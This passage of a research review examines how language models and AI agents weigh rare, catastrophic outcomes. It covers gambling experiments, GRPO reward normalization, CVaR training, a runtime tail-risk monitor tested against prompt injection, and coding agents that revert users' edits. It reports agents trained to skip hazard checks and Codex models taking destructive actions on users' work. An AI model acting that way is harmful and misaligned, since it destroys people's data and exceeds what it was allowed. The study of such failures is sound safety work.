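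The payoffs made the Iowa task easier than Horowitz and Plonsky's. Every ten draws from a losing deck bring a net loss, so a careful player can identify those decks quickly. Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble loses an average of 0.1 per round, and its outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.3. A player who judged it by its average outcome would need about 3,000 outcomes to recognise it as bad 95% of the time. This difficulty explains some of the gambling in a 100-round experiment, but not the abrupt return to the gamble two rounds after a loss.

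The type of feedback may also matter. Horowitz and Plonsky gave full feedback, which makes simple learners much more willing to risk a rare loss, while Li and colleagues gave partial feedback. With partial feedback, a model that relies heavily on recent outcomes might have left deck B after its first large penalty and never returned, which is known as the hot-stove effect. This effect is unlikely to explain Claude's success, because the same model should also have left deck D after its penalties, and Claude still chose D in 88% of the last ten rounds.

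Li and colleagues also gave more help in their instructions, which told players that some chests were worse than others and that the way to win was to avoid them. Each prompt gave the player's total points, which still included every past loss. The models may also have known the Iowa task from their training text, although Li and colleagues reworded it and changed the payoffs to reduce this risk.

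How the payoffs are written may itself affect the models' behavior. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that language models explored much more with negative rewards than with formally equivalent positive ones, although the experiment had few repetitions. But when Li and colleagues multiplied the scores or added a constant to them as a check, GPT-4o still preferred D to C.

Written reasoning and the clearer payoffs seem the most likely explanations, but the studies can't separate their effects. A better test would give one model both tasks, with and without written reasoning, and vary the type of feedback separately.

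A designer could also prevent a model from copying the last winner by removing the order of events from the record. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen models only the number of times they had tried each option and its average reward. Such a summary also doesn't show whether a poor average comes from steady small losses or from one disaster.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models on these tasks. The trained models earned more on average but sometimes abandoned an option too early, after a few poor results. None of the options had a rare large loss, so it is unclear whether the training would make models neglect such losses.

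### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Horowitz and Plonsky's rare-loss task on the leading models of 2026, but related evidence suggests that those models would do better. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested models' attitudes to risk across many settings. It found that the best 2026 models were more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones, apparently because they more often calculated expected values. A model that does this calculation does not need to choose whichever option did best in the last round.

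*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to testing recency. Eleven recent models chose between two software tools after reading how often each had succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. They also learned that the better tool had just failed by chance. With an irrelevant note in memory, they picked the worse tool only 0.4% of the time. A single recent failure therefore hardly affected them when they could see the long-run success rates.

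The result changed when the models read a lesson they had written about the failure. They then picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, although the lesson contained no new evidence. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. An agent's memory can therefore bring back recency bias even if the agent handles the record itself well.

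The effect was about 4 percentage points, rather than 18, when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Without that information, a failure could reasonably be taken as evidence that the tool had broken. Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with an option to recommend no change, reduced them to 3.1%.

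These agents gave a recent failure too much weight, which is the opposite of underweighting a rare loss. Their error could still lead to the same accident, because an agent might respond to a safe method's chance failure by writing a lesson against it and switching to a shortcut whose rare loss it has never experienced. In Nakayashiki's study, failures were also fairly common, at 7% to 20% for the better tool, and a failure only meant running the task again by hand.

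### From a 10% loss to a catastrophe

Even for the older models, the high gambling rates are weaker evidence of underweighting than they appear. Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble beats the safe option if the loss has a weight below one in eleven, or 9.1%, so a model that treated the 10% chance of a loss as 9% would be right, by its own estimate, to gamble every time. The models' return to gambling after one round is better evidence that they were neglecting past losses. Gambling also lowered their scores by an average of only 0.1 points per gamble.

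When losses are much rarer, the number of rounds an agent has seen matters more than how heavily it weights recent ones. If a loss has a 1-in-10,000 chance per round, 99% of agents won't experience it in 100 rounds, so both copiers and averagers will gamble. Better memory helps only the few agents that have experienced the loss.

We do not yet know whether a very large loss would affect those agents' choices for longer than a loss of 10 did. An experimenter could test this without waiting for a rare event by writing the record of past rounds by hand. Each record might show 300 rounds in which the gamble paid 1 every time except for one loss of 10, 1,000 or 20,000, placed 2, 20 or 200 rounds before the choice. An averager would gamble after the loss of 10 and refuse after the two larger losses, wherever they appeared. A copier would gamble in all nine cases.

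## Language models choosing from a record of past outcomes

An agent that learns by making repeated choices partly controls what evidence it gets, because it may abandon an option before seeing what it usually does. An experimenter can remove this control by giving a model a finished list of past payoffs for each option and asking for a single choice. The model can't stop sampling early or drop an option after one bad result, and it can reread the whole list while it decides. The experimenter also knows exactly how often the rare outcome appears in the list.

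The remaining influences on the model's choice are how it uses the evidence and its risk preference. Asking about the same gambles with the odds stated helps to separate the two, since risk preference should affect the choice in the same way whether the model is given the odds or a record of past outcomes.

Ge and colleagues made this comparison with 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. In one format, the choosers read the amounts and probabilities. In the other, they read 20 or 100 payoffs that the researchers had drawn at random using those probabilities. The study used three pairs of gambles:

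| First option | Second option | Expected values | Rarest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 | 100 (33%) |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 | 0 (20%) |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 7 (10%) |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. The rarest outcome had a probability of 10%, a thousand times that of the loss from the 1-in-10,000 shortcut. No pair offered a choice between a safe option and one with a rare large loss. Only the second pair had a sure option, and in its loss version the rare outcome was losing nothing.

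### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected value. For three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the correlation was between 0.86 and 1. For four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), it was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

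When lists of past outcomes replaced stated odds, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their choices little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more. The conversational models moved sharply away from expected value. They had differed from one another with stated odds but behaved much alike with lists. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value with lists.

Some of the lists were misleading. In the third pair, the option with the higher expected value has the higher average in only about 58% of 20-payoff lists and 65% of 100-payoff lists. But the reasoning models were given the same lists, and their choices stayed close to expected value, so unlucky draws can't explain why the conversational models' choices moved so far.

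The length of the list doesn't explain it either. The leading conversational models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, although the longer list is harder to add up. The reasoning models did about equally well with both.

The conversational models' choices also often depended on which option came first, which matters for anyone who gives an agent a log. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought their choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. This makes it less clear that written reasoning is why Li and colleagues' models learned to avoid the losing decks. A model may need training in such reasoning before writing it out helps.

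To see what training contributes, Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to expected value than conversational versions. But most of these open reasoning models still chose very differently when they read lists of past outcomes instead of stated odds, and the small ones ended up further from expected value than the large ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, made almost perfectly predictable choices from stated odds and erratic ones from lists. Training in mathematical reasoning therefore helps, but it isn't enough to make a model choose the same way in both formats. Only the leading reasoning models came close to doing so.

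All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Given a log, the newer models that Nakayashiki tested almost always chose the more reliable of two tools, except when there was a misleading lesson. That task was easier, because the log gave totals instead of a list of results, and the tools' success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

### How much weight the rare outcomes received

Choosing badly from a list is not the same as underweighting its rare outcomes. To estimate the weights, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which a probability p influences the choice as if it were

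w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The chooser underweights small probabilities when γ is above 1 and overweights them when it is below 1. The parameter σ, the power to which the formula raises each amount, represents the taste for risk. Two more parameters, one for gains and one for losses, describe how consistently the chooser picks the option with the highest value under the formula.

If language models simply inherited the human description-experience gap, γ should be higher with lists, and strict underweighting would put it above 1. The main fit gives a different result:

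| Chooser | γ, stated odds | γ, lists | γ, lists, alternative fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 2.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When they read lists of past outcomes, the three reasoning models had values of almost exactly 1. Three of the four conversational models had values clearly below 1, which means that they overweighted rare outcomes, and the fourth, Claude Haiku, was close to 1. GPT-4.1 reversed the gap seen in humans, underweighting rare outcomes when it read the odds and overweighting them when it read lists.

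The last column shows how much this depends on the formula. The alternative fit, which uses a single parameter for consistency and adds another for loss aversion, puts Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat far above 1. DeepSeek-Chat treated a 10% chance as about 16% by the main fit but about 0.3% by the alternative. Ge and colleagues prefer the main fit because the alternative can't separate loss aversion from consistency when every outcome is a loss. But the alternative is hard to dismiss because it matches the list-based choices of all four conversational models more closely. It is therefore unclear whether Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat overweight or underweight small chances.

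Part of the problem is that the three pairs of gambles can't always distinguish overweighting from underweighting. With stated odds, the best estimate of γ for GPT-5.1 is 0.81, yet its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 1.22. This can happen because different parameter values can predict the same choices. Under the formula, an agent with σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, which looks like overweighting, picks the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. So does an agent with σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, which looks like underweighting.

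A further difficulty is that in both pairs with a rare outcome, underweighting that outcome leads to the choice that maximises expected value. Someone who neglects the 20% chance of getting nothing will take the gamble on 5,000, and someone who gives the 10% chance of 7 too little weight will take the 20% chance of 4. A model could therefore underweight rare outcomes in these pairs and look perfectly rational. The lists provide a somewhat better test, because random draws sometimes make the option with the rarer outcome the better one.

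Ge and colleagues advise relying on broad patterns rather than treating the parameters as precise estimates. The broad pattern here is that leading reasoning models used the lists about as well as they used stated odds, while conversational models used them badly in ways that a single weight on rare outcomes describes poorly. Extending the fitted curves to catastrophes would be unwise because the results depend heavily on which fit is used. For DeepSeek-Chat, the main fit would turn a 1-in-10,000 chance into about 1 in 760, and the alternative would turn it into about 1 in 11 billion.

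### Judging a danger and accepting it

A model that interprets its evidence correctly still has to decide how much danger to accept. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to measure that decision separately from the judgment of how much danger there is. They had six language models and 100 people steer a simulated drone through wind, assign priorities to emergency patients, and divide money among three investments. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose an action, which the researchers sorted into one of five levels from cautious to aggressive. The researchers fitted a curve relating action to rating so that they could compare how two participants act when both report the same danger.

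Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks, but only with Grok 4 left out. With it included, the drone ranking has a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the others, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only six models. The models' attitudes also spanned a much narrower range than the people's.

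Models were less consistent across tasks in how sharply their caution increased with their danger ratings. The drone results need extra care because the ratings came after each flight. A pilot who flew aggressively and crashed might rate the conditions as more dangerous as a result, which would make it harder to separate judging a risk from accepting it.

The dangers in these tasks were common. Severe cases made up 20% or 42% of the patients, depending on the condition, and the market was turbulent about 40% of the time. The study is still useful for thinking about rare losses because it shows that caution can help when a model detects a danger. If the model detects no danger in a shortcut, caution will not change its choice, and a ranking like this one would not reveal the problem.

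Larger stakes can also make a model more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, and raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. Four leading models became more risk-averse as the amounts grew. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave up about 10% of the expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. But those models read the amounts in the question, while an agent that works from a log learns the size of a disaster only if the log contains one or something else describes it.

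### When the log contains no disaster

Suppose an agent receives a log of 1,000 uses of the shortcut that, like most logs of that length, contains no disasters. If the agent does the arithmetic perfectly, it puts the probability of disaster at zero and takes the shortcut. Overweighting rare outcomes wouldn't protect it, because w(0) = 0 for every value of γ.

To reach any other answer, the agent has to add knowledge from outside the log. The simplest way is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that estimates the probability of an event seen k times in n tries as

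(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming, before any tries, that every probability of disaster between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 1,000 uses without a disaster, the estimated chance of one on the next use is 1 in 1,002. If the agent also knows that a disaster would mean a loss of 20,000, the shortcut has an expected value of about −19, so the agent refuses it. The agent would accept the shortcut only after about 20,000 uses without a disaster.

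However, Laplace's rule gives the same answer for harmless actions. After reading 1,000 files without trouble, the agent would estimate a 1-in-1,002 chance that the next file causes a disaster, and would stop reading files. *A Natural Law of Succession* notes that critics have faulted the rule for giving new events both too much and too little probability. An agent with some knowledge of the world should not start from the same assumption about every action, as this rule does.

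A better approach is to use evidence from similar actions. If comparable shortcuts have caused one disaster in 10,000 uses, the agent can add those uses to its own 1,000 and estimate the risk at 1 in 11,000. The expected value is then about −0.8, and the agent refuses to take the shortcut until it has about 10,000 clean uses of its own. For reading files, evidence from similar actions would give a far lower estimate, so the agent could keep reading them. The decision depends on which past actions count as comparable, how much weight their record gets, and how large the loss would be, none of which the agent can learn from its own clean log.

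A language model has plenty of outside knowledge, but it may not use it when the prompt contains numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind choices that maximised expected value, and found that the share of answers that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% in an older GPT model to 93% in GPT-5.6. The older models in the study could usually calculate expected values too, but they more often chose a different option because of the scenario. Ignoring the scenario may do little harm when a question states all the odds. But when a log records no disasters, the scenario may contain the only sign of danger, such as a mention that the command erases a live database.

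At least one new model, Claude Opus 5, behaves differently. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, often calculating that the gamble had the higher expected value but then citing consequences that the numbers left out. Considering such consequences could help when a log contains no catastrophes. However, the study included only 50/50 gambles, and it states that low-probability extreme outcomes still need testing.

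Coin-flip experiments give some idea of how models combine prior knowledge with a record. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 flips of a coin, asked them to predict the next one, and compared the probability they gave to heads with the estimate from Laplace's rule. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went much too far towards 0% or 100%. A model that went too far towards 0% after a record with no disasters would dismiss the possibility of disaster sooner than the evidence allows. However, the extreme probabilities may show only that the models were sure which side to predict, because the best prediction is always the more likely side. The experiment also did not test rare events, since its least likely result had a probability of 25%.

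Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models often start with mistaken assumptions about a coin but revise them roughly as probability theory requires. The starting assumption is therefore crucial when a log contains no accidents, because a model that starts with too low an estimate of the danger will lower it further even if it updates correctly. The researchers also found that the flips in the prompt outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. If the same holds for risky actions, a written warning could lose influence as the list of uneventful uses below it grows.

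## Training language models on average reward

A log of past outcomes affects a language model only while it is in the input. The model's lasting habits come from training, and much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores several sampled answers to each prompt. In the basic version, each sampled answer y changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to

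(r(y) − b) × ∇log π(y)

The last term is the direction that makes the answer more likely, r(y) is the answer's reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of the other answers.

On average, these changes increase expected reward, so in theory a rare, severe failure gets its correct weight. Suppose a model takes the shortcut that fails 1 time in 10,000, and does so 10,000 times, with a baseline of 0, the reward for the safe route. About 9,999 updates make the shortcut more likely with a strength of 1 each, and one makes it less likely with a strength of 20,000. The total is −10,001, so the model learns to take the safe route. But this depends on the one large update happening and having its full effect.

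### How training loses the failure or its size

Training changes the model's weights after each batch of answers. About 90% of batches with 1,000 uses of the shortcut contain no loss, and training on those batches only makes the model more likely to use the shortcut.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of training directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. Otherwise, the probability falls only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or the model generalises from similar outputs. Direct corrections therefore become rarer as the model improves, as they did for the game-playing agents.

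They showed this with DistilGPT2, a very small language model, and the single prompt "This man is a". The model could add at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of an offensive output. Standard algorithms reduced that probability quickly at first but not much further after that.

When the loss does occur, a cap on the size of each update may limit its effect on training. Designers often use such caps to keep training stable, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Under a tight cap, a batch with a loss of 20,000 may change the weights no more than a batch with a loss of 20. If every batch changes the weights by the same amount, the 90% of batches without a loss outweigh the 10% with one.

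Many rewards also don't reflect how bad a failure is. In mathematics and coding, an automatic checker usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a program that fails one test gets the same score as one that also wipes the disk. In two of Liu and colleagues' three tasks, the reward comes from a classifier's probability, and the worst possible answer scores only one point below the best.

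Training on human preferences has a similar problem. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A common formula for the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Preference labels record which answer is better but not by how much. If everyone prefers a polished answer to a clumsy one, and the clumsy one to an answer that could kill someone, the labels are equally one-sided in both comparisons. The share of people who prefer an answer gives some information about the size of the difference, but only when people disagree.

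### Dividing by the spread of the group

Even when a reward does record severity, a popular training method can remove it. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This score replaces r(y) − b in the update.

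Suppose a model gives eight answers, seven with a reward of 1 and one with a much lower reward:

| Reward of the bad answer | Group average | Distance below average | Standard deviation | Score of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 | −2.65 |
| −1,000 | −124 | 876 | 331 | −2.65 |
| −20,000 | −2,499 | 17,501 | 6,615 | −2.65 |

The failure scores −√7 in every row, and each good answer scores +0.38. A larger loss increases the standard deviation and the failure's distance from the average by the same factor, so the size of the loss cancels out. In a group of G answers with one failure and otherwise equal rewards, the failure scores −√(G − 1).

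This can reverse what the model learns. Suppose that in every group of eight answers, four take the shortcut and four take the safe route. In a group without a loss, each shortcut answer scores +1 and each safe answer −1. In a group with one loss of 20,000, the shortcut answer that caused the loss scores −2.65, and the other seven, including three that took the shortcut, each score about +0.38.

The shortcut answers' scores therefore add up to +4 in a group without a loss and −1.5 in a group with one. Only one group in 2,500 has a loss, so training strongly favours the shortcut. Without the division by σ, the totals are +2 and about −10,000, and training correctly favours the safe route. With the division, the shortcut would have to fail about a quarter of the time before training in these groups discouraged it, however large the loss.

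*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states more generally that, because of this division, the average GRPO update usually differs from the one that would maximise the original reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain how later methods handle the division. Dr. GRPO drops it and only subtracts the average, as the older method RLOO does. DAPO discards groups whose answers all have the same reward but keeps the division for the others, so it doesn't restore the size of a loss.

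*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) drops the division because it gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 nearly the same scores as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In the paper's test, the model improved faster without the division. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how, when an agent in training fails every attempt at a task, the division can turn a tiny bonus for something other than the task into a full-sized score.

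Removing the division also has drawbacks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that the division acts as an adaptive step size, adjusting how far each update moves the model. Without it, the occasional loss of 20,000 could make training unstable. Capping the update to prevent this would again discard much of the information about the loss's size.

GRPO doesn't reduce the weight of rare failures in every respect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, show that with rewards of 0 or 1 and very large groups, it multiplies each prompt's contribution by

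1 / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of answers that succeed. This factor is 2 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 100 for one on which it fails once in 10,000 tries. So it gives more weight to how often rare failures happen, while ignoring how bad they are.

With groups of eight, however, the factors are only about 1.9 and 2.6. Almost every group for the second prompt contains no failure, and when all the answers in a group get the same reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on a large set of mathematics problems, all the answers would get the same reward in 44% of groups of eight.

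### Agents that learned to skip the check

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests GRPO on tasks in which a hidden hazard sometimes makes an ordinary action harmful. Its benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 harmless requests that an agent carries out with software tools. The hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. The agent can check for it before acting, but each check slightly lowers its reward. The paper also adapts an existing benchmark, CAPE-Bench, so that 10% of episodes contain a hidden fact that makes the requested action a violation.

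All three models they trained became less safe with GRPO. The table gives results for two of them, along with results for the researchers' alternative method, also called TAP. Harm is the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm, and completion is the share of hazard-free tasks it finished.

| Model and benchmark | Harm before training | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
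|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% | 84.6% | 74.6% |

CAPE-Bench gives the clearer evidence, because models rarely avoided the hazard on SafeTask even before training. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 4 or 8 and kept using GRPO, most episodes with a hazard still ended in a violation and the agents still rarely checked, as we would expect from σ cancelling out.

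Another version of GRPO, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training to limit violations, did little better. Qwen3-8B trained this way caused harm in 91.4% of CAPE-Bench episodes with a hazard. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a problem with adjusting weights like this. If the algorithm adds rewards and penalties before dividing by σ, changing one penalty's weight also changes the influence of the reward and every other penalty.

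The agents in the original experiment may not have underweighted the hazard. The penalty for harm was so low that acting directly earned more reward on average than checking, so an agent that maximised expected reward would also have skipped the check. The experiment with larger penalties is better evidence about GRPO itself, because it shows that raising the penalty is not a reliable fix. Repeating that experiment without the division by σ would show how much of the failure comes from that step.

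TAP keeps the division but then gives low scores exponentially more weight. In the example with eight answers, the bad answer's final score is −6.87 instead of −2.65, and each good answer gets +0.98. Groups that contain a failure therefore count for more in training, but the bad answer gets the same score whether it loses 1 or 20,000.

The method also penalises the worst answer in a group even when nothing has gone wrong. If seven answers act directly and earn 1, and an eighth checks first and earns 0.95, the cautious answer gets the −6.87. TAP therefore requires failures to be fairly common in training. Dong and colleagues included the hazard in 40% of training episodes and reweighted the episodes to match its true rate. If the hazard appeared in only 1 in 10,000 training episodes, TAP would mostly teach the agent not to check.

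*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) presents a method for training caregiver agents that excludes safety violations from the division. If a run violates a safety rule, every turn gets the same fixed negative score, so good behaviour later in the run can't make up for the violation. The penalty is the same for all violations, but a designer could make it larger for worse ones.

### Producing bad outputs on purpose

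None of these scoring rules can help if the failure never appears in training. Zhao and colleagues address this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second language model to produce bad outputs. The second model learns to imitate the first one's outputs, but with low-reward outputs made more common. If the first model produces an output s with probability p(s), the second one aims for a probability proportional to

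p(s) × e^(−βr(s))

where β controls the emphasis on low rewards. With β = 1, an output that occurs once in 10,000 times and has a reward 10 points below all the others would make up 69% of the second model's outputs. Training then makes these outputs less likely in the first model, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the DistilGPT2 experiment, RePULSe made offensive outputs far less likely than standard methods did, with almost no difference in average reward. The researchers then trained models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Among settings that made bad outputs especially rare, RePULSe gave a better combination of average performance and safety than the alternatives.

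RePULSe's main drawback is the extra computation it needs. It samples from two models, so the researchers gave the first model half as many updates to keep the total number of samples equal. Having fewer updates did little harm when training was nearly complete. When the models still had much to learn, RePULSe remained well behind standard methods, which made twice as many passes through the data.

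Bad outputs may also become harder to find as models improve. Zhao and colleagues note that a model that rarely produces them gives the second model little to learn from, and they haven't tested the method on large models. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial answers with a reward of zero to groups in which every answer is correct, which takes less compute. This gives the correct answers positive scores, but making those scores larger didn't improve performance.

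RePULSe looks for rare outputs, but the shortcut is a common action with a rare consequence, so searching for different commands won't reveal the danger. A simulator's designer can make the consequence more common, as Dong and colleagues did, and reduce its weight to compensate. If the loss occurs in 10% of simulated uses and each loss counts for a thousandth as much, a loss of 20,000 has the effect of a loss of 20. The average stays correct if the successful uses count for slightly more. OpenAI's simulated user edits stage a hazard in a similar way. But the designer has to know about the hazard, and also its true rate if the average is to be correct.

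### Training on the worst answers

Another approach is to replace the average with a measure of the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a chosen worst fraction α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

Here q(u) is the outcome at position u when outcomes are sorted from worst to best, so q(0.5) is the median. For example, if nine answers score 1 and one scores −9, the average is 0. The CVaR for the worst 10% is −9, and for the worst 20% it is the average of −9 and 1, which is −4. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

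For the shortcut, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of a 0.01% chance of the loss and a 9.99% chance of a reward of 1. Its CVaR is about −19, compared with an average of −1, because CVaR weights the loss as if it were ten times more likely than it is. Maximizing CVaR would also mean rejecting some good risks. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 20,000, the shortcut would be worth +0.5 on average, but its CVaR would still be about −4.

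A 2024 method called risk-averse RLHF trains a language model to maximise CVaR for one fixed α. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose how cautious it is. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid harmful or toxic answers and to write positive film reviews.

The table compares versions of a model with 2.8 billion parameters by their average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. Higher scores are better, and the 80% column is closer to ordinary average performance.

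| Training target | Harm avoidance, worst 20% | Harm avoidance, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of answers | 8.53 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Worst 90% of answers | 5.62 | 8.79 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Adjustable α | 8.61 | 9.38 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst 10% did not visibly worsen results on the harm task. On film reviews, it reduced the score for the worst 80% of answers from 0.90 to 0.80, but results varied so much between training runs that the drop may be due to chance. The adjustable model did not show this drop. Only describing the desired caution in the prompt of an untrained model worked poorly, with a score of 1.03 for the worst 20% on the harm task.

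CVaR also needs examples of the failure. If 1,000 uses of the shortcut all earned a reward of 1, the worst 10% also earned 1, so the shortcut still looks safe. Zhao and colleagues write that a simple version of CVaR training also wastes most of its samples, because it learns only from the worst fraction.

The smallest fraction Liu and colleagues trained on was the worst 10% of answers. They sampled 32 answers per prompt, so about three fell in that group. If the fraction were 1 in 10,000, they would need 10,000 answers per prompt to get one on average. Their upper bound on the squared error of each update grows with the inverse square of the fraction, so it would be a million times larger at 1 in 10,000 than at 10%. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but the experiments don't show that the method works for such rare failures.

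The method also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure, that prompt makes up only a ten-thousandth of the training objective, however small α is.

### Limiting tail risk while an agent works

A designer can also leave the model as it is and check its actions. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAS, a program that gives an agent a risk budget for a whole task. Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outcomes and estimates the loss from each using fixed rules and another language model. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving slightly more weight to larger losses, so the result is close to CVaR. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and has the agent propose another. After repeated rejections, it stops the task.

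The budget is 20 for the whole task. If earlier steps have used 15, TAS rejects a step with an estimated tail risk of 6, even though it would have allowed the same step at the start. Several moderate risks can therefore use up the budget even when each would pass if checked alone.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a request or in material the agent reads. Across four models, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks through the request from 77% to 45%, and of attacks through other material from 49% to 30%. Performance on tasks without attacks was 64% with TAS and 62% without it. TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation.

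When the researchers replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, attacks through the request succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Some of this difference may arise because the average cost is lower than the tail cost, so more steps fit within the same budget. A fairer comparison would lower the budget for the average until both versions rejected the same number of harmless steps.

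These attacks were far from rare, so the results provide little evidence about 1-in-10,000 failures. A sample of 200 outcomes would miss such a failure 98% of the time. TAS might still stop the action, because its rules penalise irreversible operations and tool names that contain words such as "delete" or "transfer", even when no sampled outcome goes wrong. In that case, the protection would come from what its designers already knew about dangerous actions, and the tail measure would add little.

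## Coding agents that delete data

Coding agents show how AI systems handle rare, harmful outcomes in real use. They are language models, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that write software by running commands on a real computer. Some of those commands permanently delete data. Nearly all deletions are harmless because agents are usually clearing away temporary files or their own failed attempts. Like the shortcut, a deletion usually saves a little trouble but very occasionally destroys something valuable.

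### Simulated users who edit the code

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model for the company's coding agent Codex, describes training meant to reduce such deletions. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the model was working.

One plausible reason is that an agent in training usually works alone, so any unexpected change is probably left over from its own earlier work. Undoing that change may help the program pass its tests. In a shared project, the same command can erase hours of a colleague's work.

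To address this, OpenAI added a second model to the training, which played the user and made conflicting edits. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. Like the hazards that Dong and colleagues staged, the simulated edits made a dangerous situation common enough for the agent to learn from. On a new test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the new training, scored 0.75.

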